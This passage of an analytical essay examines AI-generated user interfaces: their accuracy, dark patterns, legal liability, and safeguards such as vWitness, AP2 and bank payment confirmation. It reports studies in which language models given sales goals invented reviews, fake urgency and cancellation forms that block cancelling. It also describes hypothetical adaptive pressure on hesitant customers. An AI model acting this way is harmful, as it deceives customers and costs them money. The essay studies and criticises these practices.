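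The best-known result concerns OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2, which scored 99.9 out of 100 for usable-looking screens in the offline test but 16.7 for progress through the task. The usability score comes from an AI judge that answers five yes-or-no questions about a single screenshot, such as whether the text is legible and whether the buttons have coherent shapes. Under the judge's instructions, "a wrong-but-clean UI can score high here", so a perfect drawing of the wrong app would pass.

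Progress is L/T, where T is the number of steps in the recording and L is the number of consecutive steps from the start that the generated screens support. To count, a step must begin on a screen where the recorded action makes sense, show a believable result and leave the next action possible. The last step must also visibly complete the task. A score of 16.7 is like getting through two steps of a 12-step task before something goes wrong. The count stops at the first failure even if later screens recover, so this score does not mean that five out of six screens were wrong.

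The online test measures progress differently, by how many of a task's milestones the agent reaches in order. The table gives scores from both tests for some of the models. "Context kept" is an AI judge's rating of how well things such as search terms, selected items and saved notes persist.

| Model | Usable-looking, offline | Context kept, offline | Progress, offline | Context kept, online | Progress, online |
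|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (images) | 99.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 68.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (images) | 92.2 | 57.6 | 14.0 | 70.8 | 43.7 |
| Flux.2-dev (images) | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (HTML), without history | 98.2 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (HTML), with history | 99.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 93.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (HTML), without history | 99.6 | 46.9 | 13.1 | 57.5 | 41.4 |
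| Claude Opus 4.7 (HTML), with history | 99.6 | 65.0 | 16.4 | 83.3 | 48.1 |
| Code2World (HTML), without history | 95.8 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 38.3 | 19.4 |
| Code2World (HTML), with history | 96.0 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 54.2 | 32.2 |

Flux.2-dev drew clean screens that hardly ever responded properly to what the user did, which makes it the clearest example of why an interface shouldn't be judged by its looks. A DOM makes a screen easier to inspect, but it evidently does not make the simulated app behave better, because GPT Image 2 made slightly more offline progress than any model that wrote HTML.

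Progress scores were higher online, partly because an agent can respond to what is on the screen, whereas a recording continues whatever the screen shows. The tasks and scoring also differed, so the gap between 16.7 and 43.9 doesn't measure how much the agent helped. GPT-5.5's online scores call for some caution because the same model drew the screens, operated them and judged the results, and it may be unusually good at reading its own screens. Fu and colleagues reasonably kept the agent and judge fixed so that differences would come from the simulated apps, but a second agent and judge would have made the ranking more convincing.

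"With history" means that the model also received up to three earlier screens and the actions taken on them. Every "context kept" score in the table rose with history. Offline progress barely changed for GPT-5.5 and Code2World, and rose by about three points for Claude. The online gains were larger, especially for GPT-5.5, but MobileWorld-html-8B, a smaller model not shown in the table, scored lower in both tests. For the three models in the table, the version with history also included written instructions to keep things consistent, such as a rule that any notes the user had created must stay in their lists. Some of the improvement may have come from these instructions.

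The model's input includes only three earlier screens, so if someone saves a note and then visits four pages of another app, the input no longer contains evidence of the note. The image models had no history at all, so GPT Image 2's score of 16.7 doesn't indicate how well Solaris, which keeps track of the session, would do. The models Fu and colleagues tested date from around spring 2026, and newer ones may score higher.

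Fu and colleagues examined 200 failed sessions from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 by hand and attributed most of them to causes other than forgetting. About 42% came from missing knowledge of how apps work, such as what appears after someone taps a search bar. In another 33%, a small early error grew as the model kept building on its own output. The remaining 25% came from lost context, including vanished bookmarks and forgotten search terms.

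The manual check also showed that the AI judge tended to overlook small errors when the screens looked continuous. Many sessions with high consistency scores contained small errors that mattered for the task, such as a wrong item selected or a saved change that never showed up elsewhere. The "context kept" scores are therefore probably too high, and the overlooked errors are the kind that would cost a customer money.

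Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GenBench*, tested 12 image generators on 700 cases and found a similar gap between looks and behaviour. The leading models scored above 80 out of 100 when drawing the result of one clearly described action. When the action was given as a position on the screen, the best score for achieving the intended result was about 23.9. Both scores are ratings by AI judges, not success rates. A real mouse click arrives as a position, so a model that can draw the result of "open the settings menu" may still respond to a click on the settings icon as if the user had clicked on something else. The benchmark penalises fabricated controls only as part of a broader rating of how plausible the interface is, so it doesn't measure how often models invent them.

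### Wrong sums and small print

Wrong values are easier to count, because an arithmetic problem has one correct answer. Zhuge and colleagues tested their terminal prototype on 100 arithmetic problems that it had not trained on, and it answered 4 correctly. Wan2.1, the video generator it was built on, got none right. Google's Veo 3.1 got 2, and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71. Users can't tell from the appearance of a generated terminal whether an answer is correct.

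Zhuge and colleagues then rewrote the prompts without changing the network, and the score rose from 4% to 83%. They treat the 83% as evidence that the model can faithfully draw what a prompt describes, not that it can calculate. About half of the arithmetic captions in training had included the correct answer, to teach the model to draw it reliably, and a rewritten prompt can contain strong hints or an answer that a separate text system has already worked out. The team suggests that Sora 2 may owe its high score to a similar arrangement, in which a language model solves the problem before the video model draws anything, but also considers a stronger base model and extra training as explanations.

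It would be safer for a shop to have ordinary software add up the cart and give the total to the renderer. That would remove one source of wrong values, but the renderer can still draw the right number badly. Even with rewritten prompts, 17 of the 100 answers were wrong.

Small text is particularly prone to blurring. Wan2.1 compresses each frame and later expands it, and Zhuge and colleagues tested that step alone on real pictures of a terminal. Text 13 pixels high stayed sharp, but text 6 pixels high blurred noticeably. The overall quality scores remained strong because most of the picture is background, which survived. Fees and renewal terms often appear in the smallest text on a page, so a developer who watched only the overall scores could miss that customers cannot read those terms.

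The team also used text-recognition software to compare generated terminal screens with the real ones. After training, 54% of the characters were correct and 31% of the lines matched exactly, up from 3% and 1%. If the errors were spread evenly, almost no 20-character line would be entirely correct at 54% accuracy, so the errors must be concentrated in some lines. Many of the correct lines may also be short. Either way, a legible line is not evidence that the next one is accurate.

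### What early users of Flipbook noticed

Nobody has published a systematic accuracy test of Flipbook, but some early users tried it on subjects they knew well. They reported their results in *Website streamed live directly from a model*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One user asked for the tightening torques for their car's suspension bolts and found every figure correct. Another got accurate sizes for three species of gecko, then clicked through to a page with gibberish text and duplicated boxes.

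Other users got worse results. A diagram of solar power for a garden shed had the right parts, but the wiring made no sense. A drawing of a pressurised water reactor joined two coolant loops that must stay separate. Someone with a dismantled Mac Pro on the desk found that the labels were roughly right at first glance but every visual element was wrong. In city guides, Flipbook often identified the sights correctly but put them in the wrong places relative to one another.

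These anecdotes come from people who chose their own tests, and people who saw a striking failure had more reason to post. Still, most of the successes were facts that a language model could look up and put into words, while many of the failures involved where things go in a picture. That would fit Flipbook's design, in which one model gathers the information and another draws it.

In Flipbook, users navigate by clicking on the picture, so a wrong label is also a misleading control. One user asked for the engine bay of a Jeep Wrangler and got an attractive diagram that labelled the brake fluid reservoir as the coolant overflow tank. Clicking on it opened a page about the coolant tank, which was now in the correct part of the engine but had a completely different shape, so the two pages could not both show the same Jeep.

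## Dark patterns that no designer wrote

A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception or pressure to steer people into choices against their interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, and many researchers now say "deceptive design" instead. When a screen hides the way to cancel a subscription, for example, the company keeps collecting the money, whereas nobody profits when Flipbook labels a brake fluid reservoir as a coolant tank.

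Much of the research builds on the categories in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), for which Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites. Six of them could easily turn up on a generated screen:

| Category | What the design does | Example on a generated screen |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Slips in or hides something the person did not ask for | The cart includes a $4 "care plan" that the customer never added |
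| Urgency | Sets a deadline, often a false one | A countdown above "Upgrade now" restarts in every session |
| Misdirection | Uses layout, wording or emotion to steer attention | "Keep my plan" fills half the screen, and "Continue cancelling" is a faint grey line |
| Social proof | Points to what other people are doing | "Maria in Leeds just bought this" appears, but Maria does not exist |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | Every click on "Cancel subscription" leads to another page of offers |
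| Forced action | Demands something unrelated before the person can go on | The customer must create an account to see the total price |

A seventh category, scarcity, covers messages such as "Only 2 left".

Some dark patterns, such as Maria's purchase, are also hallucinated controls or statuses. But the faint "Continue cancelling" link works, and its label is true. An overseer could check every statement on that screen against the back end and find no errors.

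### The argument that there is no one to blame

An operator accused of showing people such screens might reply:

1. A dark pattern requires someone who intends to trick people.
2. Nobody chose the pixels on a model-rendered screen.
3. So a model-rendered screen cannot contain a dark pattern.

The first premise has support among researchers. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) defines deceptive patterns as intentional design decisions that benefit a third party at the users' expense. It contrasts these with anti-patterns, which are poor designs that come from ignorance or inexperience, such as a link labelled only "Click here!". A badly designed cancellation page may cost customers as much as a deliberately deceptive one, but a team that made the page badly by accident will probably fix it when someone points out the problem.

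Other definitions depend more on what a design does. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how people and AI agents cope with dark patterns, defines "hidden information" as concealing or obscuring options, costs or facts that matter to a decision. A screen can do that no matter who or what drew it, although the paper's general description of dark patterns still refers to designs that aim to manipulate.

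The second premise is true in a narrow sense, but it supports the conclusion only if intending a trick requires choosing the pixels. A manager who tells a design team to halve cancellations can intend a trick without choosing any pixels. The documents in the Amazon case were damaging because they showed that executives knew about the problem, and nobody had to show that the executives had drawn the pages.

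### What the law asks

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to "design, organise or operate" interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act's preamble describes dark patterns as practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect". The word "operate" also matters, because a company that designed none of the screens still operates the system that draws them.

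However, the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the EU's data protection law or Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A shop that sold only its own clothes through a generated interface would normally fall under the directive, which bans misleading and aggressive practices by any trader.

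The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring intent. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. An operator could argue that a model does nothing "purposefully", and a regulator could reply that the ban also covers effects. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which would be hard to show for one unwanted $10 upgrade.

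In the United States, the FTC can treat a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, although what a company knew can affect whether it pays civil penalties. Under California's privacy regulations, intent is a factor but not the deciding one, and an interface may count as a dark pattern if the business knows about its effect and doesn't fix it.

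EU law may soon become broader. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface and ban any interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for some cross-border violations.

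The proposal would also blacklist certain designs outright, such as false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could itself add to the blacklist, a power that Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions. The rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

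### A prompt that asks for more upgrades

Most of these laws would let a regulator act without proving that anyone meant to deceive. But intent still affects blame and penalties, and it can enter a generated interface in several places.

In the simplest case, an operator tells the model to get more customers to upgrade and doesn't say how. Two studies have tested what language models do with goals like this, but both examined generated code, not screens that a model draws as pixels.

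In the first study, *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), participants used ChatGPT to build web pages for a fictitious shoe shop. Each participant first requested a basic product catalogue or checkout page, then asked twice for changes that would serve a business goal, such as selling more of the shop's own sneaker or getting more newsletter sign-ups. The prompts had to be neutral, so they could not mention design elements such as buttons or colours, ask for something to be enlarged or highlighted, or use words such as "force". The team collected 50 sessions and kept the 20 that were complete and followed the rules.

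Of the 20 first versions, 14 contained no deceptive designs. All 20 third versions contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The third versions included discounts, customer testimonials, limited-time messages and low-stock warnings. ChatGPT had made up the facts behind them, since the shop didn't exist.

In the only reply that contained anything like a warning, ChatGPT suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance but added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". When the researchers asked participants about the morality of their pages, four objected to things such as fake reviews or unnecessary urgency. When asked who should answer for the consequences, 17 of the 20 named the person who had written the prompts, even though the design had been left to a model.

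The study had no comparison group with two rounds of requested changes but no business goal, so some of the increase may have come from the pages getting more elaborate. Discounts and prominent products are also not always deceptive, but it is hard to see an invented customer review as mere decoration.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 15 kinds of shop component, such as a search panel or a membership cancellation form. Some prompts included business goals such as "maximize conversion rate" (the share of visitors who buy), some included principles of usable design, and some included neither. The team made six attempts at each combination of model, component and type of prompt, which produced 1,080 components. Reviewers with a background in interaction design examined the components, and the team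 counted a deceptive design only if at least two reviewers agreed on it.

| Prompt | Components with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Usability principles | 46.7% |
| No stated interest | 52.5% |
| Business goals | 68.3% |

The gap between the first two rows was not statistically significant, but the rise with business goals was. The kind of component mattered even more. All 72 banners for special deals contained a deceptive design, as did 81.9% of the membership cancellation forms, compared with 5.6% of the search panels. Some of the cancellation forms offered only a "Pause Membership" button, so a customer could not cancel.

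The overall level depends heavily on what counts as deceptive. About a fifth of the instances were uses of colour, such as a red button meant to create excitement, which many people would call ordinary advertising. The annotators also read the models' explanations of their designs, because a picture alone often doesn't show what a choice is for. If a model with a sales goal wrote that a red button would boost sales, reading that may have made the annotators more likely to judge the button deceptive. This could account for part of the rise from 52.5% to 68.3%.

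Deceptive designs proved harder to remove than to add. In a follow-up with two models and six kinds of component, the share with deceptive designs fell from 54.2% to 48.6% with a prompt to avoid them, and to 38.9% with a prompt that listed human values such as privacy and informed consent. Overall, the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant. Gemini improved clearly, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed.

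These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Nobody appears to have repeated either study with model-rendered interfaces. In Solaris, a language model writes the instructions for the renderer, so the same patterns could plausibly carry over. An operator who knows about these results and still asks for more upgrades without checking the screens has little reason to be surprised by a fake countdown.

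### Training on sales

A second operator gives no such instruction, but it records which generated screens lead customers to upgrade and trains the model to produce more like them. The model will learn to draw whatever makes people upgrade, whether that is a clear price or a faint "decline" link, because the sales figures count confused customers the same as convinced ones.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an interface generator in this way. Chen, Shen and colleagues put the sales goals in the prompt, where they are easier to find and remove than if a model had learned them. But much of the method already exists. The page-writing system in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* produces several candidate pages, scores them on how well they serve the user's request and rebuilds the best one, for up to five rounds or until a page scores 90 out of 100. An operator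 could replace that score with predicted sales and create some of the same pressure towards manipulation without retraining the model.

The resulting screens may not be dark patterns under a definition that strictly requires intent, since the operator never wanted to confuse anyone. That seems to me like a weakness in the definition.

 The operator still chose what to measure and earns money from the confusion.

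### A copied checkbox and a blurred link

In the third case, a model draws an already ticked box for a $4 care plan, because many of the screens it learned from had one. Krauß and colleagues note that Mathur's team found dark patterns on at least 11.1% of the shopping sites it examined. The designer who first ticked such a box may well have hoped that customers would overlook it. The model copies the tick without that intent, but the tick works just as well. In *SusBench*, Guo and colleagues found that people avoided preselected options less than half the time.

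Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, customers can reclaim an extra payment if the seller inferred their consent from a default option, such as a pre-ticked box, that they had to reject to avoid paying. This applies whether or not anyone intended to mislead them. When a model draws the screen, the tick is only part of a picture. It costs the customer money only if the operator's system treats it as consent, and unticking the box helps only if that system registers the change.

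The last case starts with a technical fault. The screen shows a large "Upgrade" button and a small "No thanks" link, but the link is too blurred to read. Wan2.1 blurred small terminal text in much the same way. Such blurring affects all small text equally, but companies often use small text for the options they would rather people missed. A model that has learned this convention will therefore tend to blur "No thanks" more often than "Upgrade".

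No experiment seems to have tested how blurred links affect people's choices. The nearest evidence comes from cookie banners. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Nouwens and colleagues in which removing the opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. A blurred link might have a smaller effect, since people can still see that something is there and may try clicking it.

At first, the blurred link fits the description of an anti-pattern, because it comes from a limitation that the operator may not know about. Like the invented "Only 2 left" message, it no longer fits once the operator finds out and doesn't fix it. California's rule on known effects would then apply if the link concerned a privacy choice.

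### Image models that draw deceptive screens on request

In all four cases, nobody explicitly asks for deception. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, tested what happens when someone does. They gave 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures that would serve a harmful purpose, such as false records, dangerous instructions or simulated digital interactions that support deception or abuse. Five reviewers checked each request, and at least four had to agree that its harmful objective was clear.

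On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and its images also carried out the harmful requests most fully, with an average score of 4.93 out of 5 from three AI judges. Human raters compared 100 of the images with text versions of the same content and judged the images more useful for the harmful purpose. Simulated interfaces were among the categories with the largest difference.

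The requests cover far more than shopping screens, and the study doesn't measure whether the images would fool anyone in practice. It also doesn't cover how often image models add deceptive features unprompted. But an operator who wants a misleading screen probably needn't worry that the model will refuse to draw it.

### A different screen for every customer

A manipulative web page is the same for everyone who opens it, except in experiments that show visitors different versions. A generated interface can differ for each person and could also change while the person is using it. Only parts of this have been demonstrated.

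Researchers have shown that models can build a new interface for each request. In Chen and colleagues' study, evaluators preferred the generated interface to an ordinary chat with Claude 3.7 in 84% of comparisons and preferred the chat in 12%. This preference is not evidence that the interfaces manipulated people.

Krauß and colleagues also showed that a model can increase the pressure on customers when told that its last attempt fell short. One participant told ChatGPT that the site was still not selling as well as expected, and ChatGPT made the competing shoes smaller and less prominent. A person supplied the feedback in that case, but in an adaptive interface it could come from the customer's behaviour. For example, if someone hovers over "Cancel subscription", the next screen might offer a discount that expires in two minutes.

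Whether deployed systems do this is conjecture. Pandey (2026) writes in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* that AI systems adjust their messages to a user's mood and use feedback to fabricate urgency, but the paper's experiment tests a tool for detecting dark patterns, not whether systems adapt in these ways. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a generated interface pushes harder when a customer hesitates, or how many more people would give in. Solaris's language model holds the state of the session and determines what the user's actions mean, so it would have much of the information needed to apply such pressure, though Runway does not describe using it this way.

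If an interface did adapt like this, each screen might pass a review on its own even though the sequence made cancelling steadily harder. For example, the "Continue cancelling" link might be 14 pixels high the first time a customer tries to cancel, 11 the second time and 8 the third.

A reviewer can easily miss rare manipulation, even when it affects many people. If 1% of a million sessions contained a false deadline, 10,000 people would see one. It is also unclear whether a ban on interfaces "likely to deceive" would apply to each of those 10,000 screens or to the system as a whole, which shows no false deadline in 99% of sessions.

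The proposed Digital Fairness Act only partly covers personalisation. Authorities judging whether a practice is unfair could consider a misfortune or other circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, such as a recent bereavement. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising leaves out this ban. The article protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data such as health information. A customer whose hesitant clicks showed that they were tired or upset would have to rely mainly on the general ban on manipulative interfaces.

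## What a user can confirm before clicking

A customer looking at a generated screen often has only the screen to judge by. Suppose a clothing store's generated screen shows a coat above a button that reads "Pay €50". Before pressing the button, the customer may want to know whether the screen comes from that store, whether what it shows is true, and whether pressing the button will pay €50 and do nothing else.

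### One screen, three questions

A website can be reliable in one respect and not in another, although people tend to trust either everything about a familiar site or nothing. A genuine store can show a false "Only 2 left" above a button that works exactly as labelled. A fraudulent copy of the store can charge exactly the advertised €50 and send the money to a thief. A genuine store with accurate prices can still take €500 instead of €50 if something goes wrong between the picture and the payment system.

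An AI system's report can be false in several ways. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent called the email system at all, that the system returned three results, and that the emails are about the deadline. Someone who reads "Payment sent" on a generated screen has to trust that the interface contacted the bank, that the bank accepted the payment, and that the screen shows the bank's response correctly.

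Users can't confirm what a click will do by examining the screen more closely, because the model can draw the same "Pay €50" whether the request behind it is for €50 or €500. A close look can show that something is wrong, for example when two totals disagree, but it can't show that everything is right. Garbled text and odd layouts give users a reason to be careful, but these flaws will become rarer as image models improve, even if the facts behind the screens are no more reliable.

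Some of the users who caught Flipbook's mistakes could compare the picture with something else, such as a dismantled computer on the desk. A customer in the clothing store also needs something outside the picture. The customer can check where the screen comes from by looking at the browser's address bar, which a web page cannot draw on, but the address identifies only the site that delivers the picture. If one company's service drew screens for a hundred stores, the address bar might show that company's address for all of them. An operator could also sign the frames themselves. To check whether a claim on the screen is true, the customer needs the back end's record or another independent source.

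The effect of the click is probably the easiest of the three to guarantee. Even if a model draws the screen freely, a payment system still needs a structured request with a definite amount and payee, and other software can read that request.

### Binding the display to the action

Display-action binding is a guarantee that the action carried out is the one the screen showed when the person agreed. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives a precise version for coding agents, which ask a person to approve commands before running them. If A is the action about to take effect, the system must meet four conditions:

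1. A trusted component works out a description R(A) from A itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. R(A) includes every fact about A that matters for security.
3. The person sees R(A) and answers over a channel that the agent cannot draw on or use to answer for them.
4. No other action A′ ≠ A can run under the consent that the person gave for R(A).

In the store, A is the request to the payment system, which specifies a payee and an amount of €500. The generated button fails the first condition because the model draws it from prompts and latent state, not from the request. An approval dialog can also misstate the action it authorises, so adding one helps only if it meets the same conditions.

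The principle that the document on the screen should match the data a person signs is older than AI agents. Designers of digital signatures call it "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that this is never literally true, because a signature covers the bits of a file and the signer sees only one possible representation of them. The software that produces the representation therefore has to be trustworthy too. Scheibelhofer addresses this problem for XML documents in *What You See Is What You Sign*.

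In practice, people often sign without any such display. Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures since the country introduced its ID cards. The thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* explains that when they sign through a browser extension, the service provider supplies a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, and they sign it without being able to verify which document it came from. The thesis calls this "blind signing". A person who presses "Pay €50" on a generated screen is in a similar position.

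Banks use trusted displays, and so do makers of hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Weng explains that a protected chip sends the transaction details directly to the screen, bypassing software that an attacker could alter. If the computer shows €50 and the device shows €500, the owner can refuse the payment.

Building a trusted display into an ordinary computer is harder. *vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) examined two earlier designs, Fidelius and ProtectIOn, that draw part of a web page inside a protected area of the machine. Such an area is easier to trust when it contains less code, but Fidelius supported only text boxes and keyboard input, with no mouse. Neither design fully supported any of the 2,585 web forms collected for the paper. Fidelius supported at least 90% of the elements in 20 of the forms, and ProtectIOn did so in 196.

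### A witness underneath the browser

vWitness, which managed 2,255 of the forms by the same count, leaves the ordinary browser in place and watches the screen from below. It runs in a separate part of the computer that malware in the browser or operating system cannot reach. When the user opens a protected page, the website's server also sends a specification, which contains a long screenshot of the correct page and a list of its elements, with the position and proper content of each. vWitness then makes three checks:

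- **Display.** It takes screenshots at random moments, about four a second, and compares every visible element with the specification. Browsers and fonts vary slightly from one computer to another, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would raise many false alarms. Two small neural networks, one for single characters and one for patches of images, decide whether a difference is harmless.
- **Input.** It keeps its own record of what the user enters, and accepts a change only in the field where a text cursor or similar marker shows that the user is working.
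- **Submission.** It uses a function from the server to check the outgoing request against that record. If everything matches, it signs the request and the specification together.

The signature certifies to the server that the user saw the expected page and that the request matches what they entered. The screenshots never leave the user's computer.

If malware made the store's "Pay €500" button read "Pay €50", the display check would fail. If the button correctly read "Pay €50" and malware changed the amount in the request to €500, the submission check would fail. Either way, the server would receive no valid signature and could refuse the payment.

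Shuang and colleagues report that vWitness has an accuracy of 99.97% and an average delay of 197 milliseconds on a computer with a graphics processor, or 230 without one. The delay is short because most of the checking happens while the user is still filling in the form. The accuracy figure should be read with caution, because it must measure something other than the tests on whole screens. In those tests, vWitness caught 39 of 40 tampered screens and passed all 100 untampered forms, an accuracy of 99.3%. The tampered screens were Android screenshots, not web pages, and were checked without the text network. The image network missed altered text in one screenshot, which the text network then caught.

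These are good results for an early design, but vWitness can't be applied unchanged to a model-rendered interface, because it needs a known correct page to compare with and Solaris has none. Solaris's operator could save each frame as the model drew it and send that as the specification, but if the model had drawn "€50" by mistake, vWitness would certify that the customer saw "€50". This would still help against malware on the customer's computer, but it would be impractical for a continuous stream of frames, since Shuang and colleagues exclude video because checking it takes too much computation.

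vWitness also assumes an honest server, so it offers no protection against phishing, where the user is dealing with a fraudulent site from the start. With a generated store, the customer's doubts are mostly about the operator and its model, which are on the side that vWitness trusts.

### Reading the action instead of the screen

Later work checks the pending action, so the page itself does not have to be correct. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser in which an AI agent clicks on the user's behalf. Before an irreversible step, the browser reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the page's form. It shows them on a card in the browser's own frame, where the web page cannot draw, and the default answer is no. If the user approves, the browser checks that the action it is about to send matches the card.

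The team tested the card with five open-weight models on 24 scenarios, some hostile and some legitimate. The card reduced the attack success rate to zero, from between 68% and 100% depending on the model. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card never wrongly blocked one, so the failures presumably came from the agents.

A browser reads a form's details from the DOM, but a page drawn as pixels has no form to read. The nearest equivalent would be the structured request that the operator's system sends to the back end. A trusted component could read the amount and payee from that request and show them to the user before forwarding it. Nobody appears to have built this for a model-rendered interface. The operator would have to send every consequential request through that component, because the user would not see the details of a request that reached the back end another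 way.

### The bank's own confirmation

EU law already requires something similar for payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment providers to authenticate many online payments with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and the customer's phone. This produces an authentication code that the provider can accept only once. Article 5, on "dynamic linking", adds that the payer must know the amount and the payee, that the code must be specific to both, and that changing either must invalidate the code.

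In the store, the request for €500 reaches the customer's bank, and the bank's app shows "Pay €500 to this store?" The customer can compare that with the amount on the button and refuse if they differ. If the customer approves a request for €50 and something later changes it to €500, the code no longer matches and the bank must reject the payment, which it can do without knowing how the store drew its screen.

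The regulation also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they show during the process. A bank probably couldn't meet that requirement if a model drew the confirmation too, at least while models still get digits wrong.

Banks have some freedom over the rest. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the regulation prescribes no technical solution, and the customer's device doesn't have to compute the code. A separate device is harder for malware on the phone to reach, but it may have limits. Someone asked the EBA about hardware tokens that accept only digits and so can't calculate a code over a full international account number, which contains letters. If the bank uses an app on the same phone as the store, the regulation requires safeguards such as separate secure environments and a way to detect tampering. The customer still has to recognise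 the bank's app, and a model that fills the whole screen could draw a convincing picture of it.

A bank may skip this authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within limits on how many it lets through in a row or in total, so a button that read "Pay €3" could lead to a €30 payment with no confirmation. The bank may also skip it for payees on the customer's list of trusted recipients, and the regulation sets no maximum amount for these payments. A regular customer who had put the store on that list might never see the €500.

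Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on new payment rules on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to none. Parliament has yet to vote on that text, so the existing rules still apply.

### Signed purchase mandates

The bank's code covers the amount and the payee, but not what the customer is buying. If the store charged the correct €50 but sent the wrong item, the code would still be valid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, also covers the contents of the purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 because, according to AP2's website, payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, and AI agents break that assumption. A generated store also breaks it, in a different way.

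The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, works as follows when the customer is present:

1. The merchant signs a digital record of the checkout, including the items and the price. Call this record c.
2. The shopping agent prepares two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Both contain the hash H(c).
3. A "Trusted Surface" shows the purchase to the customer, who approves and signs the mandates.
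4. The merchant computes the hash of the checkout it sent and compares it with the one in the mandate. Any change to the items or the price gives a different hash, so the purchase fails.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using the protocol with a related shopping standard, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

The Trusted Surface matters most for generated interfaces. The shopping agent and the merchant can both use language models, but the specification requires deterministic code for the surface and forbids a language model from doing any of its processing. The store could use a model to draw its shelves and fitting room, but not the screen where the customer signs.

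However, AP2 does not require an independent company to run that surface. One company may take on several or all of the protocol's roles, so the operator of the generated store could also run the screen that is supposed to check it. The specification describes the finished set of mandates and receipts as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw", which is too strong a claim for a generated store. The mandates could prove that the customer signed for a €500 coat, but they would not record that an earlier screen had offered it for €50.

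AP2 also lets an agent make purchases while the customer is away. The customer signs limits beforehand, such as one coat for no more than €60, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. A €500 checkout fails automatically, but a coat that costs €59 instead of €50 goes through.

The protocol may become part of a wider standard. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard a compatible framework called Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The draft framework would give the parties to a payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

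The table shows where each safeguard would catch the mismatch. In the middle column, the request was for €500 all along and the screen was wrong. In the last column, the customer agreed to €50 and something changed the request afterwards.

| Safeguard | Screen shows €50, request is for €500 | Customer approves €50, request becomes €500 |
|---|---|---|
| The generated screen alone | Not caught before payment | Not caught before payment |
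| vWitness, if the server can supply a correct page | Display check fails | Submission check fails |
| Bank confirmation under the EU rule | Bank shows €500; the customer has to notice | Code becomes invalid; the bank rejects it |
| AP2 with the customer present | Trusted Surface shows €500; the customer has to notice | Hashes differ; the merchant rejects it |
| AP2 with a €60 limit signed in advance | Limit exceeded; rejected automatically | Limit exceeded; rejected automatically |

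### Whether people would notice the extra zero

Two entries in the middle column depend on the customer's attention. Irshad and colleagues cite many studies in which security warnings failed because people had got used to them or didn't understand them. Clear, specific and accurate warnings did better. If a store asked for confirmation at every click, its customers would soon press "Confirm" without reading.

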